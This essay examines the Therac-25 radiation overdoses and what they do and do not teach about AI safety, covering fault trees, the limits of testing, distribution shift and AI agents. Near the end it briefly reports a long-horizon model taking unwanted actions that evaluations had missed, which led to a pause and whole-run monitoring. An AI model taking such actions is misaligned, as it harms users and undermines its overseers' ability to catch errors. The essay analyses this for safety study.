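# What the Therac-25 accidents do and do not teach about AI and machine learning safety

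## What happened with the Therac-25, and what is a learned system?

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, controlled by a minicomputer. It was a linear accelerator, which speeds up electrons and sends them, or X-rays made from them, into a tumour. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, had the commercial version ready in late 1982. Eleven machines went into use, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation.

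*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) remains the standard account of what happened. Nancy Leveson researched software safety, and Clark Turner was an attorney studying for a doctorate under her. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) called the accidents the first of many, because radiotherapy machines have continued to overdose patients.

People who write about AI now use the case as a warning. How far the warning applies to today's AI depends partly on details of the machine that short retellings leave out, and partly on how today's AI differs from the program that ran the machine. That program followed rules that a person had written, whereas most current AI systems are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

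### Two beams and a turntable

Electrons do not travel far into the body, so doctors aim them directly at shallow tumours. For a deeper tumour, the accelerator has to turn its electron beam into X-rays. The Therac-25 could give both treatments, which saved a hospital from buying two machines, but the two treatments need very different beams.

According to Leveson and Turner, in electron mode the computer set the beam to an energy between 5 and 25 million electron volts (MeV) and kept the current low. Scanning magnets then spread the narrow beam to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode the energy was always 25 MeV. The electrons struck a target, which gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. Because the filter absorbed much of the radiation, the machine needed an electron current about 100 times higher than in electron mode to deliver a useful dose.

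The magnets, the target and the filter sat on one turntable with the ion chambers, which measured the dose. The turntable rotated to bring the right equipment into the path of the beam. A third position, called field light, was for lining up the patient, with a mirror and a lamp to show where the beam would fall. The designers expected no beam in that position and put no ion chamber there. Three small switches reported the turntable's position to the computer.

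If the beam comes on at X-ray strength while the turntable is in either of the other two positions, no target or filter is in its path, and a concentrated electron beam reaches the patient. Safety engineers call a system state that can lead to harm a hazard. Manufacturers had traditionally guarded against this one with interlocks, devices that physically stop the beam while the turntable is in the wrong place. In the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these with software checks.

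### The six overdoses

To give a treatment, the operator positioned the patient on the table, left the shielded room, typed the prescription at a terminal outside and pressed "B" to turn on the beam. Computer control made the setup quicker. The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Case Narrative* describes the benefit as more time to talk with patients, while Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) describes it as more patients per day on a multi-million-dollar machine.

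The machine stopped often. After a minor fault it went into a "treatment pause", and the operator could resume by pressing "P", up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Operators grew used to pressing the key. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days.

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after surgery on his back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and turned on the beam. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", a message that the clinic's manuals did not explain. According to the display, the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed "P" to continue the treatment. The reading was low because the beam had overwhelmed the ion chambers. The patient had felt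 something like hot coffee poured on his back and was getting off the table when the second burst hit his arm. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear him, and he had to pound on the door. A doctor suspected an electric shock, and the clinic went on treating other patients with the machine that day.

The table lists all six cases as Leveson and Turner report them. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads to a small area, while 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people exposed.

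| Date | Place | Prescribed dose (rads) | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Software cause established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Kennestone, Marietta, Georgia | No figure in the paper | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm; constant pain | No |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | No figure in the paper | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer on 3 November 1985; the overdose had ruined her hip | No |
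| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure in the paper | No figure; much lower than in the 1987 case | Chronic ulcer and dead tissue, then surgery; alive in 1993 with minor disability | No |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 180 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications of the overdose five months later | Yes |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | No figure in the paper | Over 4,000 (hospital physicist); 25,000 (AECL) | Died of the overdose on 1 May 1986 | Yes |
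| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 86 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April 1987 of complications related to the overdose; already terminally ill with cancer | Yes |

Nobody knows exactly how much radiation any of the six patients received, and the dose figures are rough reconstructions. The Kennestone clinic had switched off the printed treatment records, and the hospital's physicist estimated the dose from the injury. He did not believe that less than 8,000 rads could have caused it. After the second Tyler accident, the physicist there recreated the fault and measured about 804 rads, then realised that his instrument had saturated. With adjustments, he got more than 4,000. AECL repeated the test on its own machine and measured 25,000. Results varied enormously when different clinics simulated the faults, because the software set the beam's starting pulse rate to very different values on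 different machines.

Software errors may also have caused the accidents marked "no" in the last column. One timing fault explains both Tyler overdoses, and a different fault explains the one in January 1987. For the first three cases, Leveson and Turner found no way to determine which error, if any, was responsible, though they thought software probably caused the Hamilton overdose too.

Retellings also give different numbers of deaths. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a university teaching page, gives six, which would mean that every overdosed patient died. Create Digital gives four and describes the overdoses in Georgia and Ontario as fatal. Leveson and Turner do record four patients' deaths from any cause, but the Georgia patient's is not among them, and an autopsy found that cancer had killed the patient in Hamilton, Ontario. The best single figure is therefore three, counting the two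 men in Tyler and the second Yakima patient, whose deaths were connected with the overdoses. The Yakima case is less clear because he was already dying, but his survivors sued on the ground that the overdose had made him die sooner and in more pain.

### What the record rests on

No public commission ever examined these accidents the way one examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Leveson retold the story in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 textbook, and wrote there that the accidents were never officially investigated. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did review the machine at length, but as a regulator deciding whether AECL's proposed corrections were good enough.

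Leveson and Turner therefore worked from FDA files and internal memos, letters between AECL and its customers, and depositions from the lawsuits. They sought more than one source for the important facts. An FDA official and a Canadian regulator, both of whom had dealt with the case, reviewed drafts. Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about how AECL developed the software, managed the work or checked its quality, so they inferred most of what they wrote on those subjects from correspondence. AECL treated the software's design as proprietary. Leveson and Turner's explanation of the Tyler fault follows a description that AECL had supplied to the FDA, and they warned that it left some questions open. They learned almost nothing about the programmer. He left AECL in 1986, the AECL employees who gave depositions could not describe his education or experience, and a settlement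 ended the lawsuit before the lawyers could question him.

The injuries, the layout of the machine and AECL's letters are well documented. There is much less evidence about AECL's testing habits and internal culture, so an argument about AI companies that draws on either relies on inference.

### Written rules and trained numbers

The Therac-25 ran ordinary software, which one person wrote over several years, starting from the code of an earlier machine. Everything the computer did followed from instructions that somebody had typed. Roughly, one of them told the computer to set a marker if the turntable's position did not match the treatment, and not to start the beam while the marker was set. Parts of that check turned out to be wrong, but an engineer with access to the code can find and read the instructions.

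A learned system contains no such list of rules for the task it performs. The usual kind is a neural network, which despite the name is a large piece of arithmetic. Whatever goes in, whether a medical scan or a sentence, first becomes a row of numbers. These pass through a series of layers made up of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies some simple operation, such as replacing anything below zero with zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on computes

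output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the w's are the weights, b is one more adjustable number and f is the simple operation. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer: a probability that the scan shows a tumour, for instance.

The network's behavior then depends on its weights, and programmers don't choose their final values. The weights usually start out random. Training runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and calculates for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error. It then shifts each weight a little in that direction and repeats the process with more examples.

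A network with a single weight illustrates the calculation. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the right answer is 3. The network multiplies the weight by the input and gets 1, which is off by 2, so the squared error is 4. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to the weight, here −8. Because the slope is negative, raising the weight slightly reduces the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9. The output is now 1.8 and the squared error is 1.44. Further rounds bring the weight close to 1.5, which gives the right answer. Large networks have billions of weights and far messier data, but their weights are adjusted in the same basic way.

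Developers then test the network on examples left out of its training data, because a network can fit that data closely and still do badly on new examples.

Chatbots run on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next fragment of a text. Developers usually then train the model further by having people or other programs score its answers and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weights normally stay fixed during use. The model produces a probability for each possible next fragment, and an ordinary program picks a fragment, often with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text.

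Programmers still write a lot of code for such a system, including the training procedure, the layout of the layers and the software that passes questions in and answers out. But they do not write the rule that leads from a particular question to a particular answer. If a language model gives bad medical advice, generally no line of code contains the mistake. The model computed the advice from a great many weights, each of which also affects answers that have nothing to do with medicine.

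An agent is an AI model with tools and a task that takes many steps. Suppose somebody asks one to find out why some software keeps crashing. The model first outputs a request, in a fixed format, to open a certain file. A surrounding program opens the file and adds its contents to the text the model is working from. The model might then output a request to change a line, followed by a request to run the software again. This loop can go on for hundreds of steps without a person checking each one.

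A chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent's mistake can immediately delete a file or send a message. In that respect, an agent is closer than a chatbot to the Therac-25's computer, which moved a turntable and switched on a beam. An agent also combines both kinds of software. Its outputs come from trained weights, but the program that carries out or refuses its requests is normally code that somebody wrote.

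## Who cites the Therac-25 in arguments about AI, and what do they claim?

The people who cite the Therac-25 in arguments about AI are mostly software engineers, system safety specialists and responsible AI researchers. System safety is the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of machines, people and organisations together. Responsible AI is the study of the harms AI does to people and of who should answer for them. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, seem to cite the case less often.

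Some of these writers cite the Therac-25 as an example of bad code. Others cite it as an early AI failure, a case of organisations misjudging risk, or a warning about machines whose workings nobody can see. How good the comparison with AI is depends a lot on which of these points a writer is making.

### A fault in a program

Software engineers claim the least. In *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), an article in the magazine IEEE Computer, a medical physicist attributes two patients' deaths to software bugs, a poor user interface, an obscure error message and the machine's failure to shut down permanently after detecting a serious problem. AI products could have the same faults, since they contain plenty of ordinary software.

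*Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) uses the Therac-25 case to argue that independent experts should review the code of programs that interpret DNA evidence. It lists at least four errors in the Therac-25's software that could have caused an overdose. Two were race conditions, faults whose effect depends on the order or timing of events.

Researchers in formal methods, who check designs mathematically, use the machine as a practice problem. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) divides the operator's job into four stages: choosing the beam, confirming, firing and finishing. Its safety rule is that the X-ray beam may fire only when the turntable has the filter in place. The modelled machine obeys this rule as long as the operator goes through the stages in order. The analysis then adds keystrokes from outside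 the expected sequence and searches for any that break the rule. Pressing Enter several times does not break it, but going back to choose the other beam can. The operator in Tyler went back in this way when she corrected her "x" to an "e". A similar analysis in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) finds that correcting the software makes the modelled Therac-25 as tolerant of unexpected keystrokes as the Therac-20, an earlier machine in the series.

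The researchers already knew what the fault was and modelled the machine from published descriptions, so their success is weak evidence that the method would have caught the fault in 1982. The method also needs a short list of states and the steps between them. An engineer can write one for a treatment console or for the program that carries out an agent's requests, but a neural network's weights do not come with such a list.

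Many programmers probably first learn about the Therac-25 as students. Ethics Unwrapped and the Online Ethics Center both offer the case as teaching material. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023), a study of classes that use a public collection of AI failures, cites a 2004 chapter on teaching computing ethics with the Therac-25.

### An early AI failure

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who writes on AI safety, has published two lists of AI failures. Only one includes the Therac-25, as its first entry.

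The earlier list, in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), includes only mistakes made by the "intelligence" that a system is supposed to have, such as the photo software that labelled black people as gorillas and the Twitter chatbot that became abusive. It leaves out accidents with ordinary software and industrial robots, on the grounds that intelligence had no direct part in them.

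Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) began the survey of reported failures in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* with the "classic" Therac-25 overdoses. They included some ordinary software because they thought it "close enough to AI on the software spectrum" to suggest how AI might fail. They also noted that people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it becomes common. They classified the Therac-25 case as physical harm to individuals that was preventable with some difficulty and originated in design, development and operation. They also classified it as negligent, meaning that nobody foresaw the failure but somebody could have.

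Neither rule helps much in deciding what the case can teach, because two accidents can have the same cause even if only one involves AI. The 2016 list excludes ordinary software but includes a 1983 false alarm from a Soviet nuclear warning system and a factory robot that killed a man in 2015. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concede that, on the most extreme definition, any program with an "if" statement counts as AI. The 2019 list includes cases because they resemble AI, without specifying which resemblances matter.

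Other writers on severe AI risks draw on different disasters. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites work on Challenger, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), which takes many of its examples from oil and gas, the industry its author knows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a software failure, but its example is Mariner 1, a spacecraft lost because of a missing hyphen. Scale may explain some of these choices, because people who worry about catastrophes look for disasters bigger than six overdoses. These works are too few to show that alignment researchers ignore the Therac-25, and some of those researchers may well discuss it elsewhere.

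### An organisation that misjudged its risks

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed argument for learning about AI from old disasters. The title adapts *Unsafe at any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on the car industry. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model performs. Kroll, Smart and colleagues complain that AI developers equate good scores with safety.

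They start by observing that accidents can happen even when every part of a system meets its specification. The parts interact with each other and with the people who use them, so testing one part cannot show what the combination will do. Benchmarks for biased or harmful answers, and exercises in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, test a model on its own. Neither shows what happens after a hospital installs the model, gives staff too little time to check it and rewards them for speed.

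Kroll and colleagues then identify habits that made past disasters more likely. Organisations underestimated risks, rewarded growth over caution, worked in a constant rush and discouraged bad news. They assumed that safe parts would make a safe whole, and they left operators to take the blame. Kroll and colleagues find all of these habits in the AI industry too, and conclude that AI needs the established methods of system safety rather than a new science. Among other things, they recommend records of the reasons for design decisions, investigations of near misses, and internal critics with real influence over whether a product ships.

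Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, the practice that keeps large internet services running, to show that software is no exception. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and when a service exceeds that limit, engineers can hold back new features. This is a good example of an organisation restricting its own choices. But a company loses money when its own service goes down, while it may lose very little when its product harms somebody else. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that outside pressure, such as regulation, may have to supply the motive.

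The paper mentions the Therac-25 in one sentence, under poor risk perception, as a case in which overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment "by operators and regulators" led people to ignore or discount incidents. Its summary table illustrates the same lesson with Challenger and Three Mile Island. The sentence is a little unfair to the operators, who had an unexplained error code and a false dose reading to go on, and it does not mention AECL, the company that knew the design.

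The AI example that follows it is a model that American health systems used to identify patients who needed extra care. The developers used the cost of each patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money had been spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated how much care black patients needed. The developers had been worried about bias but did not notice this problem.

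Both cases fit the heading "poor risk perception", but different things went wrong. Radiotherapy patients suffered visible injuries, and people who heard about them explained them away. A patient whom the health model ranked too low would probably never have known, so there may have been no complaint to dismiss. Taking complaints seriously would have helped in Tyler, but the health systems needed somebody to compare the model's scores with how ill people were.

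The general thesis does not depend on that one sentence. But its evidence is also limited because the paper starts from disasters and works backwards, which leaves out the many organisations that rush and dislike bad news but never have a disaster. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge some gaps, for instance that the link between a diverse workforce and safety needs more study, and that nobody should assume documenting AI models reduces risk.

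Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology makes a similar case without using the Therac-25. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Nancy Leveson's lessons to AI, using as examples fatal crashes involving Tesla's and Uber's automated cars, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud, and the Boeing 737 MAX. The first lesson is that a highly reliable system can still be unsafe. Dobbe explains it by summarising an earlier paper on crime-prediction software, co-written with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI accountability. Suppose police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods because they patrol them more heavily. The arrests become training data, the software predicts more crime in those places, and the police go back. Adjusting the model's output for fairness does not stop this loop.

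Dobbe is more cautious than Kroll and colleagues about how easily the old methods carry over. In the 2022 chapter, Dobbe calls it naive to expect to apply them straightforwardly, because AI systems are so flexible that it is hard to specify what one will do and what it must never do. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. So people who agree that AI should learn from system safety can still disagree about whether some AI products can be made safe. People also dispute whether AI brings hazards that no earlier machine had.

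### A black box

Felix Beacher, who heads the healthcare technology team at the research firm Omdia, argues in *The deadly case of the Therac-25* (2022) that AI has a "black box" problem, as the Therac-25 did. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings are hidden. On the earlier machines, he writes, staff set up the equipment themselves and could understand the hardware protections, such as a fuse that blew if somebody tried to fire a strong beam with nothing in its path. On the Therac-25, software that operators could not inspect handled both setup and protection, and AECL assured users that overdoses were impossible.

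*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) explains that a Therac-25 operator could correct a prescription so quickly that the machine never registered the change, and she could not tell from the screen whether it had. A doctor who gets only a probability from an image classifier is in much the same position, because the number does not show whether the network responded to the tumour or to something irrelevant in the scan.

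AECL's engineers could read the Therac-25's code, but in a longer version of the article, Beacher concedes that a neural network is a black box even to the engineers who designed it. He adds that techniques for interpreting such models are under development. Dobbe cites a similar point from the International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, which lists developers' lack of understanding of their own models among the obstacles to managing risk.

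However, AECL could read the Therac-25's code and still missed the danger. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* recounts that a physicist and an operator worked out how to reproduce the Tyler fault through extensive testing. They found what triggered the overdose without access to the software, which AECL kept to itself. Because AECL could read the program, opacity to the makers cannot have caused these accidents, and the accidents are no evidence of what such opacity does.

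A system can also be hard to understand without being secret. AECL could have ended the secrecy around its program by letting independent reviewers examine it. When a company publishes a neural network's weights, anybody can run and test the network, but a reviewer who opens the file sees only numbers. Giving reviewers access, which suits forensic software, therefore only partly helps them understand a learned system.

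Beacher partly withdraws the comparison. He notes that most people have little idea how their fridge or car works, and that perhaps all that matters is whether a machine does well in real use. If AECL had designed and tested the software better, nobody would have needed to worry about the black box. He also thinks the right standard for medical AI is human performance, which is far from perfect. In Edinburgh in 2015, two experienced radiographers made the same mistake in a manual calculation, and a patient received twice the intended dose.

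That is a sensible standard, but it turns the argument into one about testing. Hidden workings still matter in testing, because a tester who cannot see inside a system has to guess which inputs to try. According to Beacher, the dangerous correction had to come within eight seconds. A tester who typed slowly could have worked at the console all day without seeing a problem.

Beacher gets two details wrong. He counts six fatal incidents instead of three and writes that the machine was "decommissioned" in 1987. *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003) reports that all eleven machines stopped treating patients that year and then went back into service with FDA-required safety devices.

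### What makes the comparison a good one

An accident offers a lesson about another system only if that system shares the cause of the harm, not just a similar setting. A program that reads X-rays is used in hospitals, as the Therac-25 was, but an agent that can delete a company's files might share more of the causes of the Therac-25 accidents.

Comparing the Therac-25 with the older machines helps to identify those causes. Some of its software came from them, and Beacher notes that the bugs mattered much less there because hardware protections prevented the harm. If the same bugs were fairly harmless on one machine and deadly on another, the missing protections are a good candidate for a cause. Someone applying the case to an AI product can then ask whether anything would still prevent harm if its software went wrong.

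A description of the cause can also be too broad to be useful, like "overconfidence", which fits almost any accident in hindsight, or too narrow, like "a correction within eight seconds", which fits practically nothing but the Therac-25. A useful description names something a person could change, where the change would plausibly have prevented the injury, such as the lack of any device that could stop the beam when the software was wrong.

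Some AI errors look like the Therac-25's but can occur without a fault in the program. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, imagine a skin cancer detector that is 94 per cent accurate. It will misjudge about six images in every hundred even when it works exactly as promised, and a missed cancer may be one of those expected errors. AECL had promised no overdoses at all, and the Tyler overdoses happened because its program did something nobody wanted it to do. But Cooper and colleagues also warn that developers can use expected error as an excuse. If the detector's accuracy drops after a clinic starts using it, the developers may blame the statistics when they were careless, and in that case the comparison with AECL could be fair.

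Even when an AI case closely matches the Therac-25, the comparison doesn't show how common such failures are. One series of accidents can show that a failure is possible, which is enough to refute a claim like AECL's that it cannot happen. But people study the Therac-25 because it went wrong, and hardly anybody writes about the machines of the 1980s that hurt no one, so six known overdoses on eleven machines do not give an accident rate for computer-controlled radiotherapy, let alone for AI. Anybody who claims that AI companies often repeat AECL's mistakes needs evidence from AI companies. The Therac-25 itself had no more reported accidents after the refit. Pike (2025), who wants safety rules for AI, accordingly warns in *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?* against concluding from the case that software is inherently bad, or from AI's failures that AI is inherently bad.

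## Does the lesson about overconfidence in software apply to AI?

AECL analyzed the Therac-25's safety in March 1983, two years before the first known overdose. Its engineers calculated extremely low probabilities for various dangerous failures. Leveson and Turner list unrealistic risk assessments, and overconfidence in them, among the causes of the accidents. Whether AI developers are making the same mistake depends on exactly what was wrong with AECL's calculations.

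### The errors that AECL left out

The engineers used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its causes. The top of the tree is an unwanted event, such as a beam with the wrong energy. The next level shows the events that could cause it, and each lower level shows the causes of the events above, down to small failures whose probabilities engineers can estimate, such as a broken resistor. Causes are joined by an OR gate if any one of them is enough, so the probabilities of rare causes roughly add up. They are joined by an AND gate if all of them have to occur together, so their probabilities multiply, provided that the causes are independent.

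The analysis can only be as good as its list of causes and the numbers assigned to them. AECL assumed that extensive testing, on a simulator and in the field, had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out. It also assumed that software does not wear out or degrade when copied, and that any computer errors would come from faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

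Software does not wear out, but a programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day. AECL's assumptions did not account for a computer that works perfectly and carries out a wrong instruction, which is what happened in both Tyler overdoses and in the 1987 overdose at Yakima. The claim about extensive testing was also doubtful, because AECL's quality assurance manager later testified that only a "small amount" of software testing had taken place on a simulator.

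In its fault tree, AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number in AECL's report. Judging from the report's assumptions, they think the numbers covered only hardware failures.

Leaving a cause out of an OR gate has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Suppose, for illustration, that leftover programming errors, which AECL left out, had a one in 10,000 chance of selecting the wrong mode. The OR gate would then add 0.0001 to AECL's 0.000000004, and AECL's figure would make practically no difference to the total.

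### A hundred thousand times safer

After the Hamilton overdose in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty turntable switch but could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the position sensing so that the computer could still locate the turntable if any one switch failed. It then told hospitals that its analysis indicated "an improvement over the old system by at least five orders of magnitude", or a hazard rate at least 100,000 times lower. Yet AECL wrote in its final report to the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause and could "only suspect" one.

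Leveson and Turner guess that AECL multiplied the probability of a microswitch failing by the failure probabilities of the other interlocks, treating them as inputs to an AND gate. Suppose a false position reading used to require one switch to fail and now required two. If each switch failed one time in 100,000, independently of the other, false readings would become 100,000 times rarer.

This may be a fair calculation about the switches, but the whole machine could only have become 100,000 times safer if the switches had caused at least 99.999 per cent of the danger. If they had caused half of it, a perfect repair would only have made the machine twice as safe. AECL may have been referring only to the turntable sensing, but the staff at Yakima took the claim to be about the whole machine.

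In December 1985 a patient there developed parallel red stripes on her hip. The staff considered whether the cause was her chemotherapy or the slotted trays that held shielding in the beam, but somebody had already thrown the trays away. When they learned that she slept with a heating pad, they X-rayed it and found that its wires did not match the stripes. They also wrote to AECL, which sent back two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have overdosed her.

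The hospital's physicist later wrote that they did not believe the accelerator could have malfunctioned because AECL had fitted extra safety devices in September. He quoted AECL's claim of an improvement of five orders of magnitude, which he converted to 10,000,000 per cent. The hospital recorded the injury as "cause unknown".

AECL's number therefore affected how people interpreted an injury. Anyone trying to explain a strange burn will consider how likely each explanation was beforehand, and if an overdose is supposed to be almost impossible, a heating pad seems a more likely cause. The staff used the number to discount the stripes, which were evidence that the number was wrong. They could hardly have checked it, because they had no means of investigating the machine's software themselves.

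### Deciding without probabilities

Leveson later wrote that in every software accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years, decision-makers had believed, because of a calculation, that the accident could not happen, usually in exactly the way it then did. Engineers and managers often kept believing the calculation after the accident, sometimes through several more incidents. She thinks that analysts tend to leave out whatever is hard to quantify, such as mistakes in the software's requirements, even though these factors may matter more than everything they include. She also doubts that anyone can usefully assign a probability to a particular software flaw, because anyone who knew enough to do so would know enough to fix it.

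Accident investigators mostly see the risk assessments that failed, so her cases show that a very low risk estimate can be badly wrong, but not how often such estimates are wrong. She points out that few if any scientific studies have tested whether these assessments are correct, so defenders of the methods also lack good evidence.

Leveson uses SUBSAFE, a US Navy safety programme, to answer engineers, who often object that they cannot make decisions without probabilities. The Navy created SUBSAFE after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. People making safety decisions in the programme may use only "Objective Quality Evidence", meaning statements of fact based on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. An inspection record for a weld would presumably count, but the calculated chance that the weld will fail next year would not, because nobody can verify a probability about the future.

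Before SUBSAFE, according to Leveson, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the programme's first 54 years, the Navy lost none of the submarines in it. At the old rate it would have lost about 18, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The contribution of the ban on probabilities is less clear, because the Navy also demanded verified evidence, and that demand might have prevented many of the losses on its own.

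Her rule is awkward to apply to learned systems, because their error rates can be measured. If a network mislabels 50 of 1,000 test images, anybody with the network and the images can check that its error rate on them is 5 per cent. AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹ was not based on any such measurement. But nobody can check in advance that the network's error rate will stay at 5 per cent in a hospital or on a road. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that mathematical guarantees about errors on new data exist but rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

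### How much a clean record proves

The Therac-25 at Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. Leveson and Turner do not calculate what that record was worth as evidence, but a rough calculation is simple. Suppose that every patient had the same chance p of an overdose, independently of the others. The chance that 500 patients in a row come to no harm is then (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

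(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/500 = 0.6%

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate had been higher than 0.6 per cent, the clinic would have had at least one overdose by then with a probability of more than 95 per cent. The clean record therefore suggests a rate below 0.6 per cent, or one patient in 167. In general, n independent trials without a failure put the limit at about 3/n.

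Most patients come back many times, so counting treatments instead of patients lowers the limit. The patient injured in March 1986 was due to receive 6,000 rads over about 33 visits, at 180 rads a visit. If the average patient had 20 treatments, then 500 patients had 10,000, and the limit falls to 0.03 per cent per treatment. If AECL's figure for selecting the wrong mode was also a chance per treatment, the limit is still 75,000 times that figure. AECL once told users that it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then clarified that it meant hours of use. Even with no failures, that many hours would support only a claim of less than about one failure in 900 hours.

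All of these limits assume that the trials were alike, but the treatments at Tyler differed. The fault appeared when an operator typed "x" for an electron treatment and quickly corrected it. Most treatments used X-rays, so most of the clean record did not test for the fault. The operator had also become faster at typing and editing with practice, so a correction that was harmless when she was new to the job could be deadly two years later, even though the program had not changed. AI researchers call this distribution shift, which means that people use a system under different conditions from those in which they trained or tested it.

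The dates of the Tyler accidents suggest that the risk was rising, though two accidents are too few to prove much. The clinic took the machine out of service the day after the first overdose and put it back on Monday 7 April. The second overdose happened that Friday, with the same operator. If the risk had stayed constant at one overdose in two years, or about 500 working days, the chance of another within five working days would have been about 1 per cent.

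A Therac-20 at the University of Chicago gives better evidence that one bug can cause failures at very different rates. It had the same fault, but on this machine the fault only blew fuses and tripped breakers. This could happen three times a week when a new class of students started using the machine, and then not at all for months. The physicist there found that the students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Someone who tested the machine between classes could have seen no failures for months.

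Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests on a chatbot and finds no dangerous answers. The upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers is again 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. If people then use the chatbot ten million times a day, the test results are consistent with as many as 3,000 dangerous answers a day. The real number could be zero, but the tests cannot establish that. To support a claim of less than one a day, the developer would need about 30 million tests with no dangerous answers. If users ask for things the testers never thought of, the limit no longer applies, and more tests of the same kind will not restore it.

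It can be especially hard to tell when conditions have changed for a learned system. According to the National Academies, nobody can trust a learned model on inputs that its training data did not cover, and "covered" is difficult to define. For example, practically every photograph is very different from every other when compared pixel by pixel. Current methods also struggle to detect whether a new input is covered. In the Therac-25 accidents at Tyler, by contrast, the condition that mattered was the operator making a particular kind of correction within a few seconds, and an engineer who understood the code could have written that condition down.

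The National Academies also compare the error rates that each field considers good. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent. Safety standards for critical subsystems can require failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The two numbers measure somewhat different things, since a self-driving car that misreads one video frame gets another a moment later, though whatever confused the network is probably still there. The National Academies conclude that statistical learning alone can hardly close the gap, so engineers will have to design safety-critical systems to allow for substantial uncertainty in their learned parts.

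### Where AI developers put their confidence

AECL told hospitals that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. AI developers openly say that their models make mistakes, so they have arguably already learned the lesson about overconfidence.

This is a good reply to the charge that AI companies believe their models are infallible. But a company can admit that errors remain and still be overconfident about what those errors can do. AECL's fault tree report, for example, mentioned "residual software errors" in the same sentence that excluded them from the analysis. An AI company that expects its model to err relies on tests to find the errors and on safeguards to limit the damage, so any overconfidence would be in the tests and safeguards.

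The companies' own accounts contain some evidence of that. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave limited internal access to a model trained for long tasks. Staff observed new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It built new evaluations from these failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.

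OpenAI notes that such a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. For example, if each step had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of an unwanted action, a 20-step task would have about a 2 per cent chance of at least one, and a 1,000-step task would have about a 63 per cent chance. A developer who tested the model only on short tasks could get good results and still learn little about how it behaves on long ones.

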